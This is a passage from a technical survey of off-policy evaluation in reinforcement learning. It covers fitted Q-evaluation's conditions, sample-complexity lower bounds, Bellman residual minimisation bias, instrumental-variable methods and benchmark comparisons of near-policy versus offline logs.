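One safeguard is completeness, which requires that backing up any weighted sum of the features one step, by computing the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next step, gives another weighted sum of the features. With enough data, $L$ then reproduces the true average over next steps. An average cannot exceed its largest input, so each round multiplies the worst prediction error by at most $\gamma$, apart from noise. Wang and colleagues show that the amount of data needed is then polynomial in the number of features, the desired accuracy, the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ and how thinly the log covers the least-covered direction among the features.

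Completeness is a much stronger condition than realizability. The value of the hospital's dosing program might depend only on blood pressure, because the effects of kidney function on the reward and on later health cancel out. But these effects need not cancel in the early rounds of FQE, when the estimates have not yet reached the true value. The analyst would then need kidney function as a feature to fit those estimates correctly, even though the true value doesn't depend on it.

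Adding features does not reliably make a function family complete. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2025) points out that a larger family can approximate the true value better yet be further from complete, because it must also contain the backed-up versions of all the new functions. A table with a separate entry for every state and action is always complete, but then the log must include data for every relevant entry.

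The other safeguard is low distribution shift. For every weighted sum of features $x^\top\phi$, its mean square at the next step, with the target's action, must be at most $C$ times its mean square in the log:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\phi(s',a'))^2\big] \le C\;\mathbb{E}\big[(x^\top\phi(s,a))^2\big], \qquad C < \frac{1}{\gamma^2}$$

The single-feature case explains the limit on $C$. In that case $L$ cannot exceed $\sqrt{C}$, so $\gamma L$ stays below 1 if $C$ is below $1/\gamma^2$. This limit is about 1.02 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the next steps may exceed the log by only 2 per cent in any direction. The limit is 1.23 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1.002 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The permitted excess is roughly $2(1-\gamma)$, or two divided by the effective horizon, which is close to the $1/T$ tolerance for products of weights. The separate constant for starting states only has to be finite.

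Even a log that looks near-policy can fail this test. In the earlier example, the target policy explores with probability 0.1 and the behaviour policy with probability 0.3. Suppose one feature records whether the action is the target's favourite. The favourite makes up 80 per cent of logged actions and 93.3 per cent of the target's, so $C$ is at least 1.17. $C$ could be as low as 1.02 only if the behaviour policy explored with a probability of about 0.13 or less. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so FQE may still work on this log for reasons other than low distribution shift.

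The same arithmetic shows how extra data can hurt. If an analyst adds an equal number of uniformly random actions to a log from the target policy, the favourite action's share falls to 63.3 per cent and $C$ rises to at least 1.47. The log still contains every original transition, but the regression now trades accuracy on those against accuracy on the new ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with trained neural-network features, adding random data generally raised the error.

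### Closeness to the target and breadth of coverage

Closeness to the target policy conflicts with coverage. Wang and colleagues use the example of a robot that navigates a space. Its log should include movements from many different places for good coverage, but to keep distribution shift low, it should look like the route the target policy would take.

A near-policy dataset can plausibly have low shift if the policies are very close and the effective horizon is moderate. A pure offline dataset usually can't, unless part of the logged history happens to match the target policy. The pure offline dataset may well have broader coverage, but then FQE's guarantee depends on completeness, which is a property of the features, the environment and the target policy, so collecting more data cannot ensure it. Analysts usually can't verify completeness, and Wang and colleagues could not verify it for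 their own network features.

van der Laan and Kallus try to get the benefits of closeness from a broad log. They trace the instability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring error. Regression minimises the average error over the log, but a backup is only sure to shrink errors if they are averaged over the target's own visits, or measured at their worst point. Their method therefore weights each transition in the regression by an estimate of its visit ratio. The analyst estimates these weights once and reuses them in every round.

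With exact weights, each round shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma/\sqrt{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is a second discount factor used to count the target's visits. It must lie between $\gamma^2$ and 1. Setting $\beta = \gamma = 0.99$ gives a factor of 0.995, so about 138 rounds halve the error. A larger $\beta$ speeds this up but can make the weights more variable. Completeness is no longer necessary, but the log must still cover the target's visits. If no function in the family matches the true value, the error at these settings is only guaranteed to be within about 200 times that of the best available approximation. The proof also requires a convex family of functions, which excludes ordinary neural networks of fixed size.

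### When realizability and good features are not enough

A correct linear model and varied features are enough to predict well anywhere in ordinary regression, but not in policy evaluation. The smallest counterexample, from *A Variant of the Wang-Foster-Kakade Lower Bound for the Discounted Setting* (Amortila, Jiang and Xie, 2020), has two states and one feature. State A leads to state B with no reward, and B leads back to itself with reward $r$ at every step. The feature equals the discount factor $\gamma$ in A and 1 in B, so the single weight $r/(1-\gamma)$ gives both values exactly. The log contains only the step from A to B, so more of the same data cannot reveal $r$.

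Nothing in this log depends on $r$, so even an infinite log leaves the value unknown. Yet the log is excellent by the usual standard for regression, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ the feature's mean square is 0.98 out of a possible 1. Here $L = 1/\gamma$, so $\gamma L = 1$ and every round of FQE returns the weight it started with. An analyst who starts from zero sees immediate convergence to zero, with no warning that the value is undetermined. The shift constant $C$ is exactly $1/\gamma^2$, the boundary of the low-shift condition, so the example shows that the limit in that condition cannot be loosened.

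*What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) proves that, for episodes of fixed length $H$, any method may need on the order of $(d/2)^H$ samples. In the proof, the data cover the features as well as $d$ features can be covered, and the value function of every policy is linear in them. Each step has $d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, whose features combine those of the ordinary states so that its value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times theirs. The log contains only ordinary states, but one action in them leads to the next step's special state, so the factor compounds from step to step.

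The only unknown is the average reward at the last step, where each reward is +1 or −1. This average is either zero or $(d/2)^{-H/2}$, and after $H$ multiplications the target's value is either 0 or 1. With $d = 20$ features and $H = 10$ steps, the analyst has to distinguish an average reward of 0.00001 from zero, which takes on the order of 10 billion samples. Regression backwards from the last step gives an unbiased estimate here, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon, much like the variance of importance sampling.

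The same paper gives an upper bound on the squared error for cases with low shift. Each step has its own constant $C_h$, and the bound contains the product of all of them. Over 100 steps, this product is about 7 if every constant is 1.02 and about 14,000 if every constant is 1.1.

Both lower bounds rely on logs that cover the features but not the states, so the target policy spends its time in states that never appear in the log. A log made by running a policy can always be used to evaluate that same policy, by averaging its returns. *Batch Value-function Approximation with Only Realizability* (2020) shows that realizability is enough if the log meets a much stricter requirement on the states themselves. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Szepesvári and Tan, 2026) recounts a 2022 proof by Foster and colleagues that,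 with only ordinary state coverage, the data needed can grow with the number of states, even if every policy's values are realizable.

These are worst cases, and a particular log may be much better. The coverage measure that Amortila and colleagues proposed in 2026 gives an analyst a way to check. It applies to a method called LSTDQ, which solves directly for the weights that another round of FQE would leave unchanged. The calculation starts from the target's average features at the start of an episode. It repeatedly applies the best linear prediction of the next features, adds up the discounted results, and measures how well the logged features cover the total. One version, $\hat C$, uses only the log and the starting features, and with high probability the error is at most of order

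$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\hat C\,\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big)}{n}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $n$ is the number of transitions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. In the two-state example $\hat C$ is infinite, so this check does detect the problem that FQE misses. With completeness, the measure reduces to the standard one, which asks only whether the log covers the target's average features. Li and Jiang find something similar for their reweighting method, where completeness rules out exponential growth and the coverage constant almost matches that of FQE. The bound still assumes realizability, which $\hat C$ cannot test.

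### What whole episodes add

The earlier lower bounds treat the log as a pile of separate transitions. Tkachuk and colleagues proved that keeping the episodes whole can make the problem tractable. Their method estimates the target's value to within $\varepsilon$, with high probability, from

$$n \approx \frac{C_0^5\, H^7\, d^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $d$ the number of features. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so values range from 0 to $H$. The concentrability constant $C_0$ is the largest ratio, at any step, between how often any policy could reach a state-action pair and how often the behaviour policy does.

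A state where two actions have the same value shows most clearly why whole episodes help. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 now and nothing later, while another gives 0.5 now and 0.5 later. Both are worth 1, so realizable features can be identical for the two actions. But FQE has to predict the immediate rewards, and identical features cannot separate 1 from 0.5, so completeness fails.

The new method skips states where the choice of action matters little. It follows the logged episode through them, adds up the logged rewards, and uses a fitted value only at the next state where the choice matters. This requires consecutive steps from the same episode. If the method skips only states where the choice of action changes the value by at most $\alpha$, the resulting error is at most $H\alpha$. The analyst doesn't know in advance which states these are, so the method considers many skipping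 rules and selects one under which replacing the target policy's actions with the logged ones appears, from the log, to change the value very little.

Because of the powers in the formula, doubling the horizon multiplies the required number of episodes by 128, doubling $C_0$ multiplies it by 32, and doubling the number of features multiplies it by 8. With $C_0$, $H$ and $d$ all equal to 10 and an allowed error of 1, a tenth of the possible range, the formula gives $10^{15}$ episodes. The exponential expression $(d/2)^H$ gives only about 10 million, and it doesn't exceed the polynomial until the horizon reaches about 26 steps, with the other numbers unchanged. The comparison is rough because the two results rest on different assumptions and omit constants. The theorem shows that exponential growth is avoidable, but its formula is not suitable for planning a study.

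The result also suits near-policy data badly, because $C_0$ covers every policy, not only the target. If the behaviour policy takes some action at the first step with probability 0.1, $C_0$ is at least 10 and $C_0^5$ is at least 100,000. If it instead chooses uniformly at random among three actions, that step allows $C_0$ to be as low as 3 and $C_0^5$ as low as 243. The result is more relevant to a pure offline log with deliberate, widespread exploration.

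Even with such a log, the analyst would need to know the behaviour policy's probabilities, and the value function of every policy that depends only on the current state would have to be linear in the features. If only the target policy's value function is linear, the required data can grow exponentially with the horizon even when the log contains whole episodes, as Jia and colleagues showed in 2024. There is also no known way to run the new method in a reasonable amount of computing time.

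### Loggers whose choices depend on the past

The behaviour policy in that theorem chooses its actions from the current state alone, a condition that pooled logs often violate. Even if every contributing policy looks only at the current state, the early actions in an episode help reveal which policy is running, and so what it will do next. Jajoo (2026), in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging*, proved that when the analyst cannot see the full state, dependence on history can make a log almost worthless even though it visits every state often.

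In Jajoo's example, an agent walks along one of two lanes that look identical. If its first action is to continue, it enters one particular lane, which the analyst needs to identify. At later steps it can continue in its lane or pass through a gate that puts it in lane 0 or lane 1. At the end it receives a reward of 1 with probability 1/4 in lane 0 and 3/4 in lane 1. The target policy always continues, so its value is 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the lane it enters at the first step.

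The behaviour policy chooses evenly among the three actions at the first step. It then continues with probability 2/3 until it uses a gate, after which it favours whichever gate it used last. Every action always has probability at least 1/6, and at every step after the first the agent is in each lane at least a third of the time. But using a gate removes all information about the first step, so the only informative episodes are those in which the agent never uses one. They make up $\frac{1}{3}(2/3)^{H-2}$ of all episodes, or about 1 in 22,000 when $H = 24$.

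The number of episodes needed therefore grows as $(3/2)^H$, even for an analyst who knows everything about the environment except where that first step leads. The best possible estimator discards every episode with a gate and checks whether the remaining rewards are mostly 0 or mostly 1. Importance sampling also gives the discarded episodes zero weight, so a method that treats states in a more sophisticated way cannot beat importance sampling by much here.

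Jajoo simulated the example at six horizons from 4 to 24 steps. For a 90 per cent chance of the right answer, the analyst needs 43 logged episodes at 4 steps, 1,110 at 12 and 143,982 at 24. In 512 simulated logs at each of these sizes, the failure rate was between 8.6 and 10.2 per cent, in line with the calculation. Seven fresh episodes from the target policy are enough at any horizon, because every one is informative. Revealing the lane after the first step reduces the number needed from the original behaviour policy to four.

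Adding the behaviour policy's memory to the state would make the policy depend only on the state. The shortage would then be visible, because the combination of a lane and no gate so far is exponentially rare. This example is a designed worst case, and real pooled logs may be far more informative. Still, it shows that visit counts for the recorded states are weak evidence of coverage if the logging policies were responding to something outside those states.

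### Many short episodes or a few long ones

*Sparse Additive Off-Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* bounds the estimation error for a process that continues indefinitely under unchanging rules. The bound depends on the number of episodes $n$ and their length $T$ only through the product $nT$, and it shrinks slightly more slowly than $1/\sqrt{nT}$. It is therefore the same for 20 episodes of 40 steps as for 40 episodes of 20 steps, and the estimate converges even if $n$ stays fixed while $T$ grows.

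The result assumes that $Q$ is a sum of smooth curves, one for each of a few relevant state variables. For long episodes, it also requires the dependence between two moments to decay exponentially with the time between them. If that dependence shrinks by 10% per step, the proof divides a log of 10,000 steps into blocks of roughly 90 and treats the log as about a hundred nearly independent pieces.

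Longer episodes don't make up for poor coverage, and the paper's formal coverage condition is related to low distribution shift. In every relevant direction, the mean square of the current features must exceed $\gamma^2$ times that of the expected next features under the target policy. At $\gamma = 0.8$, which the paper uses in its first simulation, the mean square of the expected next features may be up to 56 per cent larger than that of the logged features. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the margin is only 2 per cent. The condition behind the guarantee for a few long episodes is therefore easiest to meet with near-policy data or a short effective horizon.

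In that simulation, which used 20 to 50 episodes of 20 to 40 steps, the error generally fell with more episodes or longer ones. A version of FQE designed for many features had a substantial upward bias on the shorter episodes when there were 100 state variables. The guarantee that Hao and colleagues (2021) published for this version requires a minimum number of independent episodes, regardless of their length.

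The product $nT$ is the right measure only if data from late steps helps estimate values at early ones, as it does when a state's value doesn't depend on the time. In a fixed-length task, such as a game that ends after 9 moves, the same position can be worth more with five moves left than with one, so each step needs its own value function. Longer episodes then provide more data but also add more functions to learn, which is partly why the horizon appears with a positive power in Tkachuk and colleagues' formula.

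If the analyst has to estimate the distribution of starting states from the log, that further limits accuracy. With 20 episodes, this alone gives a standard error of about 22 per cent of the spread in value between starting states, which falls to about 2 per cent with 2,000 episodes.

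## An experiment that compares the two kinds of dataset directly

When Chen and colleagues tested the same estimation methods on near-policy and pure offline data, the methods ranked differently on the two. Deterministic Bellman residual minimisation (DBRM), a simple method with a known bias, did visibly badly on near-policy data, where most methods were accurate. On pure offline data it was the most stable method in the comparison, while FQE failed on two tasks. However, the two sets of logs also differed in ways unrelated to their distance from the target policy. Only three of the seven tasks had both kinds of log, and two of those three had far more near-policy data than pure offline data. The other four had no near-policy log.

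### The tasks and the logs

Three of the seven tasks come from BSuite, a collection of small reinforcement-learning tests. In Catch, the player moves a paddle to meet a falling ball. In Mountain Car, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to climb a hill. In Cartpole, a moving cart must keep a pole upright. The other four tasks (Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Humanoid Run and Walker Walk) come from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of physics simulations in which the policy sets continuous forces instead of choosing from a short list of actions. Episodes last 9 steps in Catch and 1,000 in the Control Suite tasks.

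The researchers ran each task at six levels of added randomness. *Learning Deep Features in Instrumental Variable Regression* (2020), an earlier paper that used the same three BSuite tasks, explains why this is necessary. The original games are deterministic, meaning the same action in the same state always has the same result, so one of the main sources of bias would never appear. The earlier experiments therefore replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, with a probability of up to 0.5. This randomness is part of the environment, so it affects every policy and is separate from a policy's own exploration.

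Each task had one target policy. In the BSuite tasks, this policy explored with probability 0.1, and the near-policy log came from the same policy with that probability raised to 0.3. For the pure offline log, the researchers trained another policy from scratch with a different random seed and kept every episode from its training. The seed determines the network's initial weights and its exploratory moves, so the second policy could learn to play differently.

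| Task | Near-policy training episodes | Pure offline training episodes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 20,000 | 1,800 | 11.1 |
| Mountain Car | 5,000 | 450 | 11.1 |
| Cartpole | 1,000 | 900 | 1.1 |
| Cartpole Swingup | none | 270 | – |

### How DBRM goes wrong

The true $Q$ satisfies the Bellman equation: the value of a state-action pair equals the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next pair. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides. An obvious way to find $Q$ is to make this difference as small as possible on the log:

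$$\min_Q \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \Big( Q(s,a) - \big[\, r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') \,\big] \Big)^2, \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

This is DBRM. It looks almost the same as the FQE regression, but FQE keeps the values in square brackets fixed during each round, while DBRM adjusts both sides at once.

Suppose a game starts with a coin toss. Heads leads to a state with a reward of 10, tails leads to a state with no reward, and there is no discounting. The true values are 5 before the toss, 10 after heads and 0 after tails. Even these values have an error of 5 on every logged toss, because the value changes from 5 to either 10 or 0. DBRM can reduce the total squared error by moving the two later values closer together. Its best fit is 7.5 after heads and 2.5 after tails, which gives a squared error of 12.5 per game, compared with 25 for the true values.

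In this log, DBRM still estimates the value before the toss as 5, because the two mistakes cancel. But if the log also contains many games that reach the heads state by another route, their payouts fix the value of that state at 10, and DBRM can only reduce the error by raising the value after tails. It then estimates about 3.3 after tails and 6.7 before the toss, and the second figure is a third too high. Adding more games in the same proportions would not correct this.

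Jiang and Xie give the general reason. If the reward is fixed by the state and action, the average loss for a given pair is

$$\underbrace{\big(Q(s,a) - r - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_Q(s')]\big)^2}_{\text{squared Bellman error}} \;+\; \underbrace{\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Var}\big(V_Q(s')\big)}_{\text{bias}}$$

where $V_Q(s')$ is the average of $Q(s',a')$ over the target policy's actions. Ordinary regression also has a noise term, but it doesn't depend on the function being fitted, so the best function is the same with or without it. Here the second term depends on $Q$ itself. DBRM therefore favours functions that assign similar values to all the states that might come next, even if those states are really very different.

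The term would disappear if the analyst had two independent next states for every logged state and action, because multiplying the two resulting errors gives an unbiased estimate of the squared Bellman error. Baird proposed this "double sampling" in 1995. It is possible with a simulator, which can be reset to the same state and run again, but a hospital chart records only one next state for each treatment decision.

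*Deterministic Bellman Residual Minimization* (Saleh and Jiang, 2019) points out that a deterministic environment would produce the same next state both times, so one sample is enough. The variance and the bias are then both zero. The paper also proves that a little randomness does limited harm if the true values of the possible next states are close together. When Saleh and Jiang added random actions to Mountain Car, the performance of their method, DBRM, fell gradually but substantially, while Q-learning, an iterative method related to FQE, got only slightly worse. The error in the coin-toss game also grows with randomness. With the heads state fixed at 10, the estimate before the toss is exact if tails never comes up, about 0.5 too high if tails comes up one time in ten, and 1.7 too high if the coin is fair.

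However, the bias can be nonzero even in a deterministic simulator. Saleh and Jiang note that if a function family cannot distinguish two states, differences in what follows them look like randomness. For example, if a network cannot distinguish a slightly tilted pole from an upright one, the same input appears to lead to different outcomes. DBRM can then be biased even at the lowest of the six noise levels.

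### How FQE and instrumental variables avoid the bias

FQE avoids the bias by keeping the next-state values fixed. In the coin-toss game, the first round learns the payouts of 10 and 0. The second round averages these fixed values to get 5 and cannot pull them closer together. The bracketed target is still noisy, but as in ordinary regression, the noise does not depend on the function being fitted. Chen and colleagues argue that this explains much of the benefit of a common technique in deep reinforcement learning, in which programmers compute the targets with a copy of the network that they hold fixed for a while.

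They were interested in a different solution, which comes from economics. Suppose an airline wants to know how ticket prices affect demand. Prices and demand both rise during holidays, so an economist using a simple regression could wrongly conclude that high prices attract passengers. Fuel prices affect ticket prices but have no direct effect on how many people want to fly, so the economist can avoid this mistake by looking only at the changes in ticket price that fuel prices explain. A variable used in this way is called an instrument.

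Policy evaluation has the same problem. Rearranging the Bellman equation gives

$$r = Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a') + \text{noise}$$

The noise includes the randomness in which state the environment moved to next. That next state is also one of the inputs, so the input and the noise are correlated, just as ticket price and holiday demand are. The current state and action can serve as the instrument because they influence the next state but do not predict whether the outcome will be lucky or unlucky.

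One family of methods uses the instrument in two stages. The first stage predicts features of the next state and action from the current state and action, and the second fits $Q$ using these predictions instead of the observed features. With linear features, this is classical two-stage least squares, which Bradtke and Barto applied to value estimation in 1996. If the first stage learns the whole distribution of next states, the procedure amounts to learning a model of the environment.

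Adversarial GMM (AGMM) works differently. It trains $Q$ against a second function $h$, which looks for state-action pairs where the errors do not average to zero. In outline, the method solves

$$\min_Q \max_h \; \mathbb{E}\Big[ h(s,a)\,\big(r + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\big) \Big] - \text{penalty}(h)$$

The error is not squared here, so randomness in the next state averages out and one sample of that state is enough. The penalty stops $h$ from growing without limit. Like the test functions in the balance conditions for visit ratios, $h$ has to come from a rich enough family, or an error in $Q$ may go undetected. The method also requires training two networks against each other, which can be harder than minimising a single loss.

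### What happened on each kind of log

On the near-policy logs, most methods gave accurate estimates. Distributional FQE, which learns the whole distribution of future returns and then takes the mean, was the most accurate. AGMM, which was not designed for policy evaluation, came close to the established methods. DBRM's bias was visible.

The earlier paper reports similar results for near-policy data. Its logs came from the target policy with 20 per cent random actions added, and it treated FQE as the "gold standard". In Catch and Mountain Car, the closest competitor was a two-stage method called DFIV, which matched FQE at some noise levels. In Cartpole, an adversarial method called DeepGMM did slightly better than DFIV, and both were a little worse than FQE. Two other instrumental-variable methods did poorly in all three games, so using an instrument to remove one particular bias doesn't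 guarantee that a method is accurate.

On the pure offline logs, no method was best on every task. FQE failed on Humanoid Run and Walker Walk, and DBRM was the most stable overall. The paper presents these results mainly as plots across tasks and noise levels.

More recent work has not found a method that is best in every case either. In *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations*, Biswas, Li and Zhu (2026) compared a new adversarial method with FQE and an older adversarial method in six environments, repeating each experiment 100 times. In a simple five-variable simulation, the mean squared error was 0.018 for FQE and 0.144 for the new method. In a task where a robot arm opens a tap, it was 1.96 for FQE and again 0.144 for the new method. The older adversarial method did worse than FQE in all six environments.

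The logs for the robot tasks came from a mixture of the target policy and a more exploratory one, so they were closer to near-policy data than to the history of a separate training run. FQE's error on the tap task was still about 14 times that of the new method. Evidently, some methods can struggle even when the logged data resembles the target policy's behavior.

### Why the order could reverse

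DBRM's bias is only one of several kinds of error that affect these estimates at once. A small log gives noisy averages. The network may be unable to represent the true $Q$, or the intermediate functions that FQE has to fit along the way. The log may lack the actions that the target policy would take next. Training can also fail, either because errors grow from one round to the next or because two competing networks do not converge. The total error depends on which of these is largest, and that can change with the log.

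The near-policy logs reduce several of these errors. Most of these logs are large, and the behaviour policy's most likely actions are also the target's, so the logs contain many examples of actions the target would take. Because the other errors are small, DBRM's bias is easy to see.

The coin-toss game shows how much of this can come from size alone. Suppose the coin is fair and the heads state is still fixed at 10. With 400 logged tosses, the typical error is 0.25 for FQE and about 1.7 for DBRM. With 4 tosses, the typical errors are 2.5 and 2.8. The bias is still present in the small log, but it adds little to the error from noise. DBRM is still slightly worse, so the example can explain why its disadvantage shrinks with a small log, but not why it would do better than FQE.

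DBRM probably does better than FQE only when FQE becomes unstable. In a pure offline log, the target policy's next actions may be rare, and FQE's errors can then grow from round to round. DBRM minimises a single loss function throughout, so it has no sequence of changing targets through which errors could grow. According to Saleh and Jiang, a 2010 study by Scherrer similarly found that, for linear functions, the iterative approach was marginally better, but only when it was numerically stable.

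This is a plausible explanation for the failures on Humanoid Run and Walker Walk, but a failed estimate alone does not show which error caused it. These are long tasks with complicated bodies to control. The network might have been too limited, the training settings might have suited other tasks better, or the log might have contained no examples of the target's way of walking.

### Stable does not mean accurate

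DBRM's stability on offline data is useful only if its estimates are also close to the truth, since an estimator that always returns zero is perfectly stable too. There are good reasons to doubt that a low loss means the estimates are accurate.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, consider a value function that is too high by 1 for every state-action pair. With $\gamma = 0.99$, its Bellman error is only 0.01, because nearly all of the mistake appears on both sides of the Bellman equation and cancels. If the errors are instead +1 or −1 at random, the average size of the Bellman error is about 1. Both functions are wrong by 1 everywhere, but the first has a Bellman error about a hundred times smaller. More generally, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

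These figures use the exact Bellman error, so double sampling doesn't cause the problem. A gap in the log makes it worse. In the earlier two-state example, where the log contains only the unrewarded step from A to B, values of 99 for A and 100 for B give a Bellman error of zero at $\gamma = 0.99$, whatever B's true value is. DBRM can therefore reach zero error without learning anything about the true value.

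Fujimoto and colleagues also trained networks on a million transitions from the target policy. Directly minimising the Bellman error produced a lower Bellman error than FQE but a higher average value error, and the discrepancy got worse with data from other policies. This doesn't fit easily with DBRM's good results on Chen and colleagues' offline logs.

Saleh and Jiang's experiments suggest the same thing, although they used DBRM to learn a good policy instead of evaluating a fixed one. When DBRM collected its own data in deterministic games, it did at least as well as Q-learning. When both methods learned from data collected by another policy, DBRM got much worse in Cartpole and Mountain Car and failed completely in Acrobot, where the task is to swing up a two-link arm. Q-learning was largely unaffected. Saleh and Jiang suspected that DBRM is more sensitive to differences between the logged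 data and the policy being learned.

The results may conflict because learning a policy is a different problem from evaluating one. In learning, $a'$ is whichever action currently has the highest estimated value, so an early mistake also changes which actions are used in later updates. In one of Saleh and Jiang's examples, DBRM drifts towards an action that never appears in the log, so there is no data to correct the error. In evaluation, the target policy is fixed, and a wrong estimate cannot change which actions it would take. This may explain why DBRM does better in evaluation, but it cannot explain the results of Fujimoto and colleagues, who also evaluated fixed policies. The tasks, networks and training settings also differed. It would be unwise to choose DBRM for a new pure offline log just because it was stable on these seven tasks.

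Choosing between the methods using only the log is also difficult. Comparing them by Bellman error favours DBRM almost by construction, because DBRM minimises it. Biswas and colleagues tried several selection rules that don't need the true value, and none consistently found the setting with the lowest error.

### Four factors in a 100-state process

Chen and colleagues also ran an ablation on an artificial process with 100 states, varying the dataset size, the features, the randomness of the environment and the distribution shift one at a time. With so few states, a researcher who knows the transition probabilities can calculate the true values exactly, without running test episodes.

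The theory predicts a different pattern for each factor. A larger log should reduce the noise in every method but leave DBRM's bias unchanged. More randomness should increase that bias and make every method's averages noisier. The features matter most for FQE, because a few shared features may not be complete, whereas a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair always is. Greater shift leaves fewer examples relevant to the estimate and, with shared features, can also make FQE unstable.

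These factors can also strengthen one another. When a table has a separate entry for every state-action pair, shift is fairly harmless if even the rarest pair appears a thousand times, but not if it appears only twice. A small process is useful for studying such effects, but it cannot show how much each factor contributed to FQE's failure on Humanoid Run, where the states are continuous and a neural network has to generalise between them.

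### Distance, size and task changed together

The main experiment's design cannot show that pure offline logs are hard because their policies are far from the target. In Catch and Mountain Car, the pure offline log came from a different source than the near-policy log and also had one-eleventh as many episodes. If sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, as it usually does, the difference in size alone would make the noise 3.3 times as large.

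Cartpole comes closest to a fair comparison. Going from 1,000 episodes to 900 should increase sampling noise by only about 5 per cent, so a much larger drop in accuracy would need another explanation. But equal numbers of episodes can still contain different numbers of transitions. An untrained Cartpole policy soon drops the pole, which ends the episode, so the early part of a training run may add very few transitions. In Mountain Car, a policy that can't get up the hill keeps driving until time runs out, so the early part may add many. Catch is the only environment where the ratio of transitions is sure to equal the ratio of episodes, because all its episodes have the same length.

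The choice of tasks is a bigger problem for the claim about FQE. Its two reported failures were on Control Suite tasks, none of which had a near-policy log. The study therefore didn't test whether FQE would have worked well on near-policy data from a task such as Humanoid Run. FQE's large error in the robot-arm experiments by Biswas and colleagues suggests it might have failed there too.

The noise levels are not a clean test of DBRM's bias either, because replacing actions with random ones also makes different policies behave more alike. In the three-action games, the target policy normally takes its most probable action 93 per cent of the time, while an untrained policy that picks at random takes that action 33 per cent of the time. When the environment replaces half of all actions, these figures become 63 and 33 per cent. Added randomness therefore increases DBRM's bias while reducing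 some of the distribution shift that harms other methods.

A direct test would be easy to set up, since Chen and colleagues released their code and datasets. A researcher could draw 1,800 episodes at random from the 20,000 near-policy episodes of Catch and compare the results with those from the 1,800 pure offline episodes. The task, target policy and amount of data would then be the same, so any remaining difference in error would probably be due to the source of the log. The researcher could do the same with 450 episodes of Mountain Car, but would also have to match the number of transitions. For the Control Suite tasks, the researcher would first have to record near-policy logs.

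Even that would test only one kind of pure offline data, the history of a single training run. Hospital records or the logs of a finished product may contain much less variety. The comparison also covered methods that estimate $Q$, not importance sampling. Importance sampling multiplies the action ratios from every step of an episode, so long episodes are a problem for it even when the log is near-policy.

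With only one target policy per task, the experiment also could not show whether the estimates would put several candidates in the right order.

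## Experiments that vary mismatch, dataset size and episode length

Chen and colleagues changed the source of the log, its size and sometimes the task all at once in their main comparison, and varied these factors separately only in their 100-state ablation. Other researchers have run controlled experiments with more methods and larger tasks. This is fairly easy in a simulator, where they can choose both policies and generate as many episodes as they need.

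Voloshin and colleagues ran the broadest of these studies, with 33 methods in eight environments. Four methods used importance sampling, eight were direct methods such as FQE, which estimate values or a model of the environment, and the other 21 were hybrids such as doubly robust estimators. Episodes lasted from 2 steps in a small graph to 1,000 steps in Enduro, an Atari racing game. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and scored the estimates by relative mean squared error, the squared error divided by the square of the true value. A score of 0.01 means the estimate is typically off by about 10 per cent.

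No method performed best in every condition. The most successful was MAGIC, which combines importance weighting with another method's value estimates. Using estimates from FQE, it came within 10 per cent of the best score in 30 per cent of the conditions. FQE alone did so in 23.7 per cent. The best form of importance sampling did so in only 4.7 per cent, according to an earlier version of the study by Voloshin and colleagues.

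### Episode length against policy divergence

To compare conditions, Voloshin and colleagues measured mismatch as

$$\left(\max_{s,a}\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_b(a \mid s)}\right)^{T}$$

This measure of mismatch is the largest action ratio in any state, raised to the number of steps in an episode, so no episode's weight can exceed it. It is easy to compute because it depends only on the two policies and the horizon. It is also a worst-case measure, since a single state with a large ratio can determine it even if neither policy often visits that state.

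Voloshin and colleagues started with short episodes and similar policies, then raised this measure to the same level in two ways, by lengthening the episodes and by making the policies differ more. Longer episodes made the estimates about 10 times less accurate, while a larger policy difference made them about 100 times less accurate. If these factors refer to relative mean squared error, the typical error grew by a factor of about 3 with longer episodes and about 10 with the larger policy difference.

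An invented example shows how two logs with the same value of the measure can differ. Suppose the target policy takes one of two actions with probability 0.9. If the behaviour policy takes that action with probability 0.6, the largest ratio is 1.5, and the measure is about 657 for 16-step episodes. If the behaviour policy takes it with probability 0.178, the largest ratio is about 5.06, and the measure is about 657 for 4-step episodes. The expected squared weight is about 160 for the long episodes and 440 for the short ones. For the same number of episodes, the log with long episodes also contains over 13 times as many examples of the target's usual action, which helps methods such as FQE that learn from single transitions.

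Voloshin and colleagues conclude that policy divergence can matter as much as horizon length, or more. This is evidence against the common belief that length is always the main problem. But the factors of 10 and 100 come from one pair of scenarios, which were equal only on a worst-case measure, so they don't give a general rule for comparing the effects of length and divergence.

### What longer episodes do to each estimator

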